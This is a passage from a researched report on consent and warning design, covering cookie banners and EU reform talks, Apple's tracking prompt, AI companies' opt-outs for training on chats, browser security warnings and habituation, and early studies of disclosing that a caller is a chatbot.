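Refusing therefore makes a substantial difference on average, but it does not stop tracking. Of the 602 sites where the audit's software managed to refuse, 62% made more tracker requests afterwards than before. The average barely changed, so most of these increases must have been small or offset by decreases at other sites. The 43.4 requests made before any answer may be the more serious problem, because the law requires consent first. However, a request to a tracker doesn't always involve storing a cookie, so the count alone doesn't show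 how many sites broke the law.

The same audit cites earlier work in which 65.4% of sites offering a reject option still set analytics or advertising cookies after a clear refusal. *Measuring Compliance of Consent Revocation on the Web* (2024) found that when users withdrew consent they had already given, the number of advertising and analytics cookies did not fall on most of the websites tested.

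### Clicks and preferences

Advertisers and privacy campaigners can both cite real clicks, because measured acceptance rates for cookie banners range from near zero to above 90%. A later version of *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026) reports a follow-up survey of 320 participants in the original experiment, 471 other Americans and 471 people in the EU. On average, respondents rated the importance of controlling their browsing information at 4.4 out of 5, with little difference between the groups. Yet most participants in the experiment had accepted most of the cookies offered.

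| Measure | Result | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Quantcast's count, 2018 | Over 90% consented | What people clicked on the banners its clients used |
| Utz and colleagues, boxes ticked or empty | 84% or 0.16% of those who answered accepted everything | How far the default decides the result |
| Farronato and colleagues, neutral banner, ordinary browsing | 61% accepted, 14% rejected, 22% closed it | What people choose when each answer takes one click |
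| The same answers, adjusted for what people thought closing meant | 62% meant to accept, 30% to reject | What people were trying to do |
| Nouwens and colleagues, people shown their own past answers | 11 of 40 disagreed that these matched their ideal | Whether people stand by their answers |
| Lin, survey | 95% preferred a banner with a visible reject button | Which design people want when choosing it costs nothing |

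The adjustment in the fourth row matters because 52% of participants believed that closing the banner rejected cookies, and only 22% believed that it accepted them. Most American websites treat closing the banner as acceptance. As a result, many people who closed it to reject cookies ended up accepting them. Click counts don't show this, because the website records no error.

The fifth row also needs care. Nouwens and colleagues write that 25 people's behaviour did not match their ideal, but 11 of those 25 "somewhat" agreed that it did and 3 were neutral. The 11 who disagreed are stronger evidence of a mismatch. Their most common explanation was the design of the pop-ups.

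A prompt can change what users click without showing what they prefer. To count as a preference, an answer should stay the same when unrelated parts of the design change. The user should also know what each option does, including closing the window, and should stand by the answer when shown it later. Pre-ticked boxes fail the first test completely. The neutral banner does much better on that test, since reordering the buttons changed acceptance by less than 4 points, but most people were still wrong or unsure about what closing it did.

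The 61% is therefore probably the best available estimate of how many Americans will accept cookies when refusing is just as easy, but it doesn't measure how many want tracking. Participants who accepted everything most often said they trusted the site, found accepting convenient or wanted the site to work properly. Among the few who chose particular categories, 83% allowed cookies for preferences and functions, but only 7% allowed them for advertising. In the German survey, 28 of the 94 people who said what they expected "decline" to do thought it would shut them out of the site. Someone who accepts to avoid being shut out may not want to share any data.

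### The fight over a browser signal

If a quarter of answers reflect a firm preference and the rest mainly reflect the design, asking the same question on every site looks wasteful. Farronato and colleagues put a price on it. Participants spent 7.34 seconds on a neutral banner and visited 53 sites a week:

7.34 seconds × 53 sites ≈ 6.5 minutes a week.

At the average American wage of $36 an hour, that is worth about $4. Their economic model compares several policies and finds that banning manipulative designs would make each user better off by $0.60 a week. Letting people choose once in the browser improves on even the best banner by $3.70. The model assumes a banner on every site every week, which overstates the burden wherever sites remember an answer. It also treats the choices people make on a neutral banner as their true interests. Even so, the ranking is fairly robust. Lin calculates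 that a well-designed banner would match the browser setting only if people valued their time at about $3 an hour.

Browsers have been able to send users' privacy preferences to websites for years. An early signal, Do Not Track, failed because websites could ignore it. Its successor, Global Privacy Control, has some legal backing in California, but *Global Web, Local Privacy* (2026) notes that it is not yet widely adopted. Apple's tracking prompt partly avoids the problem of ignored preferences because the operating system can enforce the user's answer against apps.

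On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding Articles 88a and 88b to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. Article 88a would have let people refuse consent with a single click, and Article 88b would have required websites to obey a machine-readable choice sent by the browser.

Privacy groups such as noyb have long wanted an automatic way to refuse cookies. Nineteen organisations behind the "Kill the cookie banner" campaign urged lawmakers to keep the Commission's idea, which they consider the only real simplification in the package, according to Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies*. *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they want signals to be binding for each company and purpose.

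Publishers have objected to browser-wide choices since earlier attempts to reform the ePrivacy rules. They fear that a refusal set once and then forgotten would cost them advertising income from readers who might have agreed if asked, and that the few companies that make browsers would come between them and their readers. The experiments partly support the first concern, because acceptance on the neutral banner was higher for sites people already knew, and a general refusal would lose those agreements unless the browser allowed exceptions. But protecting income that depends on a hidden reject button is a poor reason to keep asking readers for consent.

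A single "yes" to every website would also fail legally, because consent under the GDPR has to be specific and informed. The law sets no such conditions for refusing, so a signal that only refuses would avoid the problem. The campaigners want users to be able to choose by company and purpose so that acceptance can be valid too, but this could recreate the settings page that almost nobody opens.

Germany and Google opposed Article 88b, as Dachwitz (2026) reported in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*. Google makes the most popular browser and also sells targeted advertising, so a binding rule could require it to build a browser setting that its own advertising business would have to obey.

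The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed Article 88b from its draft on 18 June 2026. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Council's final negotiating position, agreed on 21 October, drops both new articles. Under that position, websites would not have to obey a browser's signal, and they would not need consent for six listed purposes, including measuring advertisements that depend only on the page the visitor is reading. After a refusal, a site would have to wait four months before asking again.

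The waiting period would help people who keep refusing on the same sites. Someone who regularly visits 53 sites and refuses on all of them would see 159 banners a year if each site asked again as soon as the wait ended. At 7.34 seconds each, that would take about 19 minutes a year, far less than 6.5 minutes every week. The wait would not reduce banners on sites the person had never visited. A site can also honour it only if it recognises a returning visitor, so people who regularly delete their cookies could still be asked each time. Fewer repetitions might also slow habituation, although Farronato and colleagues found no significant difference in choices between people who saw banners at most every 10 minutes and those who saw them at most every hour.

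None of this is law yet. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament has a position, and its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. According to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026), the camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October. In *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), KIberblick expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, so the binding signal could still return.

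## Apple's tracking prompt and AI companies' training opt-outs

Website operators decide whether to honor a user's answer to a cookie banner. Since April 2021, iPhones have shown users a similar prompt about tracking by apps, and the operating system enforces part of the answer. Tracking is off until the user agrees, whereas most chatbot companies that train their models on users' conversations do so unless the user objects.

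### How App Tracking Transparency works

Apple assigns each iPhone and iPad a random number called the Identifier for Advertisers (IDFA). If a game and a shopping app both send the same number to an advertising company, the company knows that one person uses both. App Tracking Transparency (ATT) controls which apps get the number:

1. In the settings, users can turn off tracking requests from all apps at once. Apps may not ask anyone under 18.
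2. Any other user may get a prompt in Apple's standard format, asking whether the app may track their activity "across other companies' apps and websites". The developer chooses when to show it and adds a line about the purpose.
3. The user taps "Allow Tracking" or "Ask App Not to Track".
4. If the user agrees, the system releases the number. If the user refuses, or the app never asks, the system withholds it. An app may not show the prompt again after a refusal.

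Apple's rules also forbid apps from identifying people by other means after they refuse tracking. The operating system can't fully enforce this rule, so choosing "Ask App Not to Track" blocks access to the IDFA but is only a request not to use other methods.

No law required Apple to show this prompt. EU and UK law already required apps to get consent for such tracking, but many had not asked for it. Kollnig and colleagues, who also tested Apple's privacy labels, found it worrying that a few changes by one company seemed to have done more for data protection in apps than years of effort by regulators.

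### Opt-in rates and advertising revenue

Before Apple introduced its App Tracking Transparency (ATT) prompt, apps could read a phone's advertising identifier unless the user had turned on a setting called "Limit Ad Tracking". *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023) compared this opt-out arrangement with ATT's opt-in prompt, using records of about 30 billion advertising slots a day in 19 countries. In the United States, the share of Apple advertising traffic that advertisers could track fell from 74% on 1 April 2021 to 17% a year later. On Android phones, which had no such prompt, the share stayed at 94%.

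The 17% is the product of four shares. Adults accounted for 93% of the traffic, 54% of adults had left tracking requests on, apps asked 93% of those, and 36% of the people asked agreed:

0.93 × 0.54 × 0.93 × 0.36 ≈ 0.17.

These are shares of advertising traffic, so heavy users count for more. The second factor is the most surprising, because people could have refused each app as it asked. Before ATT, 21% of adults had opted out in the settings, and afterwards 46% had. Some may have been tired of the prompts. Phones thus already offer the single, enforceable refusal that the EU's member states have declined to require of browsers, and many people use it.

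Published opt-in rates vary widely. Weeks after the prompt launched, the analytics firm Flurry reported rates of 4% in the United States and 12% worldwide, according to IAPP's *Apple gets 4% US opt-in rate under ATT*. Another firm, Adjust, reported 16% in May 2021 and 25% the following year, according to IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*. By 2025, vendor data showed rates of just under 51% in France and 47% in Germany, according to CMOtech UK.

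More people may have started to agree, but the firms also count differently. Flurry's *App Tracking Transparency Opt-In Rate* explains that its "denied" category combines two groups that Apple does not separate: people who refused in the prompt and people who had switched off all requests. Counting both groups as refusals would lower the 36% in Kraft and colleagues' data to about 19%.

Advertisers need a user's permission in both apps to connect an ad in one with a purchase in the other, according to the measurement firm AppsFlyer. If half of users agree in each app and the two answers are unrelated, only a quarter agree in both. The real share is probably higher, because someone who allows tracking in one app is more likely to allow it in another.

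For app publishers, the loss depends on how much more advertisers pay to reach someone they can track. In the United States they paid 51% more for a slot in the same app. Setting the untrackable price at 1, Kraft and colleagues calculated:

(0.17 × 1.51 + 0.83 × 1) ÷ (0.74 × 1.51 + 0.26 × 1) ≈ 0.79.

Average revenue per advertisement therefore fell by about 21%. Across the 19 countries, the average fall was 15%, ranging from 5% in Romania to 26% in Brazil. These are estimates based on prices in February 2022. They assume that the price gap was the same before ATT and that people who allow tracking would not be worth more to advertisers for other reasons. One of the three researchers also runs an advertising-technology company. Advertisers kept increasing their spending on the iPhone in the longer run, by 26% from 2023 to 2024 in the vendor data, compared with 10% on Android.

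### Tracking after a refusal

Kollnig and colleagues tested two versions of 1,759 British iPhone apps, one from before Apple's new tracking rules and one from after. They ran each version for 30 seconds and recorded the data it sent. On the phone with the newer versions, they had refused tracking for all apps. Of the older versions, 26% sent the IDFA over the internet, while none of the newer ones did. The part of the refusal that Apple could enforce was therefore fully effective in these tests.

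Apps contained about as many tracking libraries (ready-made code from advertising and analytics companies) as before, with an average of 3.7 before the change and 3.6 after it. The average number of tracking domains they contacted on opening rose from 4.0 to 4.7, partly because Google reorganised its services. Many apps still sent details such as the phone's model, language and system version. A company can combine enough of these details to recognise an individual phone, a technique called fingerprinting.

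The researchers found nine apps doing this. Code from Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, sent details of the phone to a server, which returned an identifier that the apps could share. The researchers told Apple in November 2021. When they checked again the following February, some apps were still fetching an identifier, and others had begun encrypting the exchange so that outsiders could no longer read it. Nine is a small number, but the researchers could only observe data leaving the phone, so they couldn't tell how often companies match users on their own servers.

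Apple's definition of tracking also leaves out most of what Apple does. It covers linking an app's data with data from other companies, so a company that owns many services can combine its own records without asking. *Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store* (2026) describes a test in which researchers searched the App Store for "muslim pro", a prayer app, tapped the advertisement at the top of the results and installed the app it promoted. The phone sent Apple a record of these steps, along with identifiers for the user and the device. The user's answer to the ATT prompt does not affect this data collection.

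### The competition cases

European competition authorities have mostly accepted the purpose of the prompt and objected to how Apple applied it. France fined Apple €150 million in March 2025. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Targeted advertising*, consent given in Apple's prompt was not valid under French data-protection law, so publishers had to show a second prompt. Users therefore had to agree twice to allow tracking, but could refuse it once. Apple at first did not ask users for consent for its own advertising, and later used a single prompt. France's data-protection regulator advised that small changes could have made one prompt serve both purposes without weakening users' protection. Apple has appealed, and as of April 2026 the Paris court had not ruled on the merits, according to *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*.

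Italy also fined Apple €98.6 million over the prompt in December 2025. JURIST's *Italy fines Apple $116 million for breach of competition law* (2025) describes the prompt as imposing an unlawful "double consent" requirement.

In August 2026 Germany's Federal Cartel Office closed a four-year investigation by making Apple's offered changes binding. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple ändert App-Tracking-Abfrage nach Druck des deutschen Bundeskartellamts*, reports that the word "tracking" will disappear from the prompt in Germany and other European countries, although Apple maintains that its rules were lawful. Apple will also remove "possibly discouraging symbols and wording", and apps will be able to explain why they want the data and combine the two consent requests. Tsai (2026), in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany*, quotes a comparison in which the refusal is the top button in the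 prompt for other companies' apps and the bottom one in Apple's prompt for its own advertising.

The regulator had reason to think the difference between the prompts mattered. In an online experiment with American and British adults, 25% agreed to Apple's own prompt and 13% to the one it requires other developers to show. The stricter prompt put off people who said they liked personalised advertising even more than average. It also made more people believe, wrongly, that the app was reading their location. A low opt-in rate, like a high one on a cookie banner, therefore reflects the prompt's design as well as what people want.

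Still, Germany could have achieved equal treatment by making Apple describe its own advertising just as bluntly. Reuter (2026), in *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design*, argues that users lose a good warning under the settlement, and Dachwitz (2026), in *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, predicts longer and more complicated prompts. With a combined prompt, users would at least answer once instead of twice. Whether they understand it better will depend on what app developers write in it.

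### How chatbot companies ask about training

Conversations are valuable training material because they show what people want from a chatbot and where its answers fail. King and colleagues' Stanford analysis found that six US developers trained on users' chats by default. The practice was new at Anthropic, one of the six, which announced on 28 August 2025 that it would train its Claude models on new and resumed chats from personal accounts, free or paid, unless the user declined. It would keep the chats of users who allowed this for up to five years, instead of 30 days.

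Existing users saw a pop-up about updated terms, with a large "Accept" button and a smaller switch for training that was already on. They could postpone the decision for a few weeks, but then had to answer to keep using Claude. Users who pressed "Accept" agreed to both the new terms and the training unless they first tapped the switch to turn it off.

The other large companies used settings or forms. The table describes the arrangements for personal accounts in 2025; business customers generally had different terms.

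| Company | How a user could refuse | Limits of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Turn off the switch in the pop-up, or later in the settings | Did not remove chats from models already trained |
| OpenAI | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" in ChatGPT's data controls | Applied to new conversations |
| Google | Turn off the activity setting in Gemini | Also stopped Gemini from keeping a normal chat history |
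| Meta, in the EU | Submit an objection form | Did not cover a person's appearance in other people's public posts |

Google users who wanted to return to past conversations had to leave on the setting that allowed training. Meta's opt-out covered adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram as well as their exchanges with its AI, all of which it used for training from late May 2025. Meta notified European users by email and in its apps, with a link to the objection form. Most users outside Europe had no equivalent right to object.

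None of these companies has published the share of users who refused, though each could easily count it. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how many people noticed the question, let alone understood it. The nearest comparison is the old "Limit Ad Tracking" setting, which was also an opt-out in a menu. People who had turned it on accounted for 21% of American adults' traffic. People might guard their conversations more closely than an advertising identifier. On the other hand, iPhone owners gave up little by refusing, while some chatbot users may think that training improves a product they like. The comparison is too loose to give a specific figure, but it makes widespread refusal unlikely.

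### Why the default decides so much

Effort is the simplest reason. To opt out of training in ChatGPT, a user has to learn that the setting exists, find it and change it. In the cookie-banner experiments, about four seconds of extra work deterred most people who would otherwise have refused, so having to go through a menu is a considerable obstacle.

Many users never weigh the effort involved because they don't know there is a decision to make. This inattention affects settings most, but it also affects pop-ups when people press the biggest button without reading. A default can also look like advice. Someone with no firm opinion may assume that a switch already turned on is the normal choice, or the one that makes the product work properly.

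These causes call for different remedies. Equal buttons reduce the difference in effort, an unavoidable question reaches users who overlook a setting, and a switch with no preset position removes the implied recommendation. ATT does all three once the prompt appears, because the user must tap one of two buttons and neither is selected beforehand. The fall from 74% to 17% therefore combines the effects of a changed default, an unavoidable question and Apple's discouraging wording, which Kraft and colleagues' data can't separate.

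### What the EU proposal would leave of the prompt

Under the GDPR, consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data. Another is legitimate interest, which lets a company use data without consent when its interest outweighs the rights of the people concerned. AI companies already often rely on this ground for training, although that use is legally disputed.

In October 2026, the Council of the EU adopted a negotiating position that would settle much of that dispute in the companies' favour. According to KIberblick, a new Article 88bis would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. They could not deliberately collect sensitive data, such as health records, for training on this basis. If they found any, they would have to delete it or, where that was impossible, keep it out of the system's answers. People would keep a right to object.

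This reversed the member states' April draft, which had rejected such a clause, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify their use of real data, and Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to singling out one technology in a law meant to cover all technologies, Ströbele Romero reported. Aura Salla, one of the two members leading the European Parliament's work on the package, argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. But noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that European firms lack both the data and the capital to compete, so American companies with decades of records would benefit most.

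The privacy group also says the clause would make AI companies' interests prevail automatically. KIberblick's interpretation is less drastic, because the balancing test is part of legitimate interest and would still apply. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who challenges a company in court, but under either interpretation the company would not have to ask users first.

People would still have the right to object, which noyb points out the GDPR already grants. That right is weaker than a refusal in Apple's prompt, because the law ties it to a person's particular situation and lets a company override it by showing compelling grounds. Companies would still have to tell people about the right clearly and separately from other information, perhaps with a link to a form like Meta's. Someone who has never used the chatbot, but whose old posts are in the training data, may not see that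 notice.

Under the proposed rules, advertisers would still need Europeans' consent to track them across apps, while AI companies would only have to offer an opt-out before training on users' conversations with their chatbots. Like the cookie rules in the same package, this could still change in the negotiations.

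## Browser security warnings

Browser security warnings are one of the best-documented cases of notices that became more effective, because browser developers have reason to design them well and can count how millions of people respond before trying another version. Developers gain little when users ignore a security warning, whereas websites that ask about cookies and AI companies that ask about training usually benefit when users agree without thinking.

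### What a warning says

A browser warning usually fills the page where the site would have appeared. Some warnings concern the site itself. Chrome and Firefox both check addresses against Google's list of sites that spread malicious software (malware) or trick people into giving up passwords and other details (phishing), and the list is rarely wrong.

When a browser connects to a secure site, the site proves its identity with a digital certificate from an organisation that the browser trusts. If the certificate fails the browser's check, the browser shows a certificate warning, which engineers call an SSL warning after an encryption system. Someone on the network may be impersonating the site to read or alter what the user sends, or the site's owner may have let the certificate expire. The browser usually can't distinguish between the two.

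A user who sees a warning can leave or click through to the site, but the browser removes the click-through option if an attack is certain. Someone who leaves a bank's site, for example, can often try again on another network or phone the bank instead, so the warning comes while the user can still act on it.

Warnings also work much better when they interrupt people. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes an earlier experiment in which 60 people received fake shopping emails. The phishing succeeded against none of those who saw Firefox's interrupting warning, 45% of those who saw Internet Explorer's interrupting warning, and 90% of those who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, which did not interrupt them. Most AI labels are also passive, like the padlock that marks a secure connection, which none of 16 people browsing normally looked at in another study.

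### How often people clicked through

In 2013 many security experts believed that users ignored warnings. In laboratory studies, half or more of participants often clicked through certificate warnings. But in one of those studies, over 40% said being in the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

Akhawe and Felt instead used statistics that people had agreed to share with Google or Mozilla, which develops Firefox. The data covered more than 25 million warnings, mostly from May and June 2013. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through.

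| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most users heeded the warning. The Firefox certificate figure is the least certain, because it comes from only 10,976 warnings on pre-release versions of the browser, compared with 16.7 million in Chrome. People who volunteer their data may also be less cautious than average.

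Chrome users clicked through 82% of certificate warnings about an issuer the browser didn't trust, but 57% of those about an expired certificate, which suggests they weren't indifferent to the warnings. Chrome gave the reason in the main text. Firefox showed it in a second window, which people reached only after starting to bypass the warning, and the type of error made little difference for Firefox users. Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain why people ignore warnings, either. Firefox users on Linux, who tend to be technically skilled, clicked through 35% of phishing warnings, compared with 9% on Windows, although Linux offers no extra protection against phishing.

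The 37-point gap between the browsers' certificate warnings is harder to interpret. The number of clicks could explain it, since bypassing the warning took three in Firefox and one in Chrome. But Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took more clicks to bypass than Firefox's, and people still bypassed them more often. A few seconds of extra effort changed many answers on cookie banners, but someone who has already decided to visit a site probably cares more about getting there than most people care about cookies.

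Some of the gap came from how the browsers handled errors. Chrome did not let users bypass certificate errors on certain important sites, including Google and PayPal, so its figures left out cases where people might have been most careful, which could account for up to 15 points. Firefox also remembered exceptions, so it did not repeat a warning that a user had already bypassed. If someone left one faulty site but visited another nine times, Firefox would record one click-through in two warnings (50%), while Chrome would record nine in ten (90%).

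An experiment within a single browser avoids most of these problems. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Almuhimedi, 2014) describes a test of six designs over 130,754 warnings. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) reports that when Chrome displayed a version of Firefox's warning, adherence, the share of warnings after which people did not proceed, rose from about 30% to 44%. The paper attributes between a third and a half of the gap between the two browsers to design.

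### Chrome's redesign

Felt and colleagues then designed a new certificate warning for Chrome. They wanted people to understand the danger or, failing that, to stay safe. The old text described a certificate from "an entity that is not trusted by your computer's operating system" and required an eleventh-grade reading level. The new heading was "Your connection is not private", and a sentence below it warned that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. The new text required less than a seventh-grade reading level.

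The new layout also made the button for leaving bright blue, and the link for continuing was plain grey text that appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced".

The researchers used 7,537 survey responses to compare the wording with Chrome's old text and three other browsers' warnings. In one question, they asked what might happen if someone ignored the error while checking email. Respondents could answer that a hacker might read the email, which was correct, or that the computer might get malware. With the new text, 49% answered correctly, compared with 38% with the old text and the 50% expected from guessing.

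Respondents also had to say what a hacker might see if the user ignored the error on a bank's website. Only 18% chose bank statements alone, the same share as with the old text. Most chose every option, including documents on their own computer. People correctly thought an attack was more likely on a banking site than on a film site, but they did so whichever warning they saw.

In the field experiment, Chrome randomly showed users of its pre-release editions different versions of the warning. Adherence was 30.9% with the old warning and 32.1% with the new text in the old layout. With more than 4,000 warnings in each group, a 1.2-point difference could easily be chance. Adding the new layout raised adherence to 58.3%. A yellow background, which the researchers had expected to help, did worse than grey, at 53.3%.

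Google released the grey version to everyone in August 2014. Adherence rose from 37% in the month before the release to 62% afterwards, and was still 61% around the end of the year. This comparison has no control group, but its result is consistent with the experiment. The rise lasted for months, so novelty probably doesn't explain it.

People behaved more safely without understanding much more, because the layout made the safe choice easy to recognise and take. Someone who read nothing could still press the blue button. A notice can therefore sometimes change behaviour without the understanding and belief that disclosure rules rely on.

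Chrome's security warnings hide the link for continuing to a dangerous site, much as some cookie banners hide the reject button. This suits security warnings because it protects users from attackers, and leaving a dangerous site is better for almost everyone. It suits consent prompts much less well, since hiding the reject button helps a company collect data.

Felt and colleagues recognised the risk and wanted to convince users rather than confuse or trick them. They had seen no complaints from people who couldn't find the link, but they couldn't count those who became frustrated or switched browsers. They also couldn't tell which warnings involved real attacks, so the rise to 62% shows that more people turned back but doesn't measure how many attacks the warning prevented.

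### When it is reasonable to ignore a warning

Many certificate warnings are false alarms. In a presentation also called *Improving SSL warnings*, Felt lists causes such as a computer clock set to the wrong time, antivirus software and the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. A user who heeds a false alarm gives up a visit to a harmless site.

A hypothetical example shows when heeding warnings is worthwhile. Suppose people visit secure sites a million times, and attackers interfere with 10 of those visits. The browser catches all 10 attacks but also gives false alarms. Ignoring a genuine warning costs $200 on average, while turning back from a harmless site costs $1 in lost time and convenience.

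| | False alarms on 1% of safe visits | False alarms on 0.1% of safe visits |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine warnings | 10 | 10 |
| False alarms, approximately | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of warnings that are genuine | 0.1% | 1% |
| Cost of turning back from harmless sites | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Losses avoided | $2,000 | $2,000 |

In the first column, people who heed every warning lose more than they gain. In the second, they come out ahead, although the danger and the wording of the warning are the same. The break-even point comes when the share of genuine warnings, *p*, satisfies

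*p* × $200 = (1 − *p*) × $1,

so *p* = 1/201, or about 0.5%. Below that share, a user who can't tell genuine warnings from false ones does better to ignore them all.

How reliable a warning must be to be worth heeding depends on what the user could lose. For a dissident who risks prison, heeding even a very unreliable warning may be sensible. Felt and colleagues cite Syrian users who saw certificate warnings when the country's telecommunications ministry allegedly attacked Facebook users. Most people clicking past a warning on hotel Wi-Fi have much less at stake.

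The example also helps explain why people clicked through certificate warnings more often than malware warnings, nearly all of which are genuine. Getting users to follow warnings more often helps them only if enough of the warnings are worth heeding, and a developer can sometimes help users more by removing false alarms than by making a warning more persuasive. The same applies to an AI agent's permission prompts if nearly every action it asks about is harmless.

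People don't weigh these costs very accurately. In a laboratory experiment, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (*Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*) studied how much people would pay for warnings of different accuracy. When the danger was unlikely, participants did not lower their offers enough to reflect the cost of extra false alarms. If legislators have the same tendency, they may require too many warnings about rare dangers.

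*Warning* (2026), an article in the Journal of Behavioral Decision Making, explains how even useful warnings can backfire. They may draw attention to behaviour that is usually rewarding, such as texting while driving, and people who learn from experience give too little weight to rare outcomes. Clicking through a browser's certificate warning also usually brings an immediate reward and no visible harm, though the article isn't about browsers.

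### How quickly people stop noticing

Even accurate warnings can lose their effect through habituation. Akhawe and Felt found signs of this in Chrome, where users clicked through the most common certificate error faster and more often than the others. The median click-through took about 1.7 seconds for that error, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. But some people may have clicked quickly because they recognised a harmless error on a site they visited every day.

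Laboratory experiments can control how often people see a warning. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further repetitions.

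In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues extended this to a working week. They scanned 15 people on five consecutive days and tracked their eye movements. Participants saw 40 different warnings four times a day, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The others changed by gaining a symbol or a red background, or by jiggling or zooming when they appeared.

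Participants' eyes paused at an average of 9.1 points on the screen on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight. The average fell by about 0.25 with each repetition within a day, or roughly 0.75 between the first viewing and the fourth, then rose by about 0.37, or about half of that drop, by the next morning. The brain scans showed no significant recovery on the last day.

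Changing the warnings slowed the decline in eye movements within a day by about a third but did not improve the overnight recovery. In an earlier report on the scans, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs Over Time?* (2017), Vance, Kirwan and colleagues conclude that habituation is an automatic response, not wilful carelessness. However, the participants were fifteen young adults who looked at 260 images a day in a scanner, which is very different from ordinary computer use.

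The 2018 paper therefore also includes a three-week field experiment with 102 students, who installed and ranked apps on their own phones. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting photos or charging their credit card, and tested them on these rules beforehand. Students saw about five warnings per weekday, and roughly a third of these included a risky permission.

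At first, students in both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%. Five warnings a day were thus enough to cause a large decline in rejections, even among people who knew the rules.

Habituation may not explain all of that decline. The apps were safe, so students who ignored a warning may have learned that doing so was harmless. But both groups could have learned this, so it doesn't easily explain the 21-point difference between them. Three weeks is also too short to show whether people eventually get used to the changes, and the researchers had 16 designs to rotate. A chatbot reminder that repeats the same words every few hours is more like the unchanging warning.

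### Making people look at the important words

Changing a warning's appearance may draw attention to it but not to the part that matters. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues studied this in 2013 by repeatedly showing people a dialog box and then changing its message. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues report that only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a 2014 follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to about a third of its previous level.

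Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also tested designs with a small obstacle that required users to attend to the key information before they could choose the risky option. Felt and colleagues report that such obstacles led to better decisions about installing software. They suggest that an extra step deters people and gives them more time to look at the warning.

Obstacles can also annoy people, particularly when most warnings are false alarms. Indiana University's *Fear as a Complex Emotion* (2025) summarises research on phone security notifications, which found that users tended to accept the recommendation if they felt more fear than irritation and reject it if they felt more irritation. A design that forces attention every time could therefore make some users less cooperative.

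### Habituation from other notices

People can also become habituated to a warning they have never seen. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues recruited 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, participants had to dismiss a box reporting their score. Some saw a security warning after the first picture, before any of these boxes, and others saw it after dismissing 14.

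When the warning was a permission request that closely resembled the score box, the 14 earlier boxes multiplied the odds of clicking through by 2.6, raising the share of people who did so from about 25% to 46%. Each group had only about 60 people, so the true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 5.6. The researchers found no significant increase for two warnings that looked very different from the score box, but few people clicked through those at all, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

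A journal article with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and another fMRI study by the same team. It confirms that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to unfamiliar security warnings. This can happen even when people consciously know that the two are different. Designers can reduce the effect by making warnings look distinctive or require a different kind of response.

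This supports Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection that each new disclosure weakens the others, at least for notices that look alike. Software companies usually want a consistent style, and regulators often want standard notices that people can recognise. Both aims make it harder to make an important warning look different from the boxes people dismiss every day.

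## Telling people they are talking to an AI

An AI-identity notice tells most chatbot users something they knew before they started typing, unlike a browser warning, which alerts users to a danger they could not have seen. When researchers first tested AI-identity notices, far fewer people expected to be talking to a machine, and disclosure appeared to have a very large effect.

### The early experiments

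Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied sales calls to more than 6,200 people. The journal publisher's summary, INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, describes them as customers of a financial services company. The researchers randomly assigned each customer to a human seller or to a chatbot with a tightly structured script. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When customers learned before the conversation that the caller was a bot, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%, for example from 10 customers in 100 to about two.

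Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, and they rated it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic than other customers did, although it was the same bot. Disclosure had a smaller negative effect when it came later, and among customers who already had experience with AI. The finding about experience matters most today because it suggests that the effect shrinks as people get used to talking to machines.

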